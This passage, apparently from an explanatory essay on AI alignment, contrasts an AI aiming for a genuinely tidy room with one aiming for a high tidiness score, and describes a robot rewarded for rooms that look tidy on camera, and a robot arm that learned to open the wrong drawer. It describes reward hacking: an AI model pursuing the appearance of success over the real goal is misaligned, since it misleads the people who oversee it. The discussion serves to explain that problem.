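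An AI that aimed for a tidy room rather than a high tidiness score might avoid this problem. It would still compare plans, but it would have a reason to avoid plans that merely fooled its own judgement, because they wouldn't achieve its aim. Its idea of tidiness could then be somewhat inaccurate without the AI searching for the inaccuracies. But giving it that aim is difficult. If people reward a robot for rooms that only look tidy on camera, it may learn to aim for that appearance, and it would pursue that aim just as hard. The robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer had no planner and wasn't aiming for a high score. It had only learned from a reward that didn't distinguish between the drawers.
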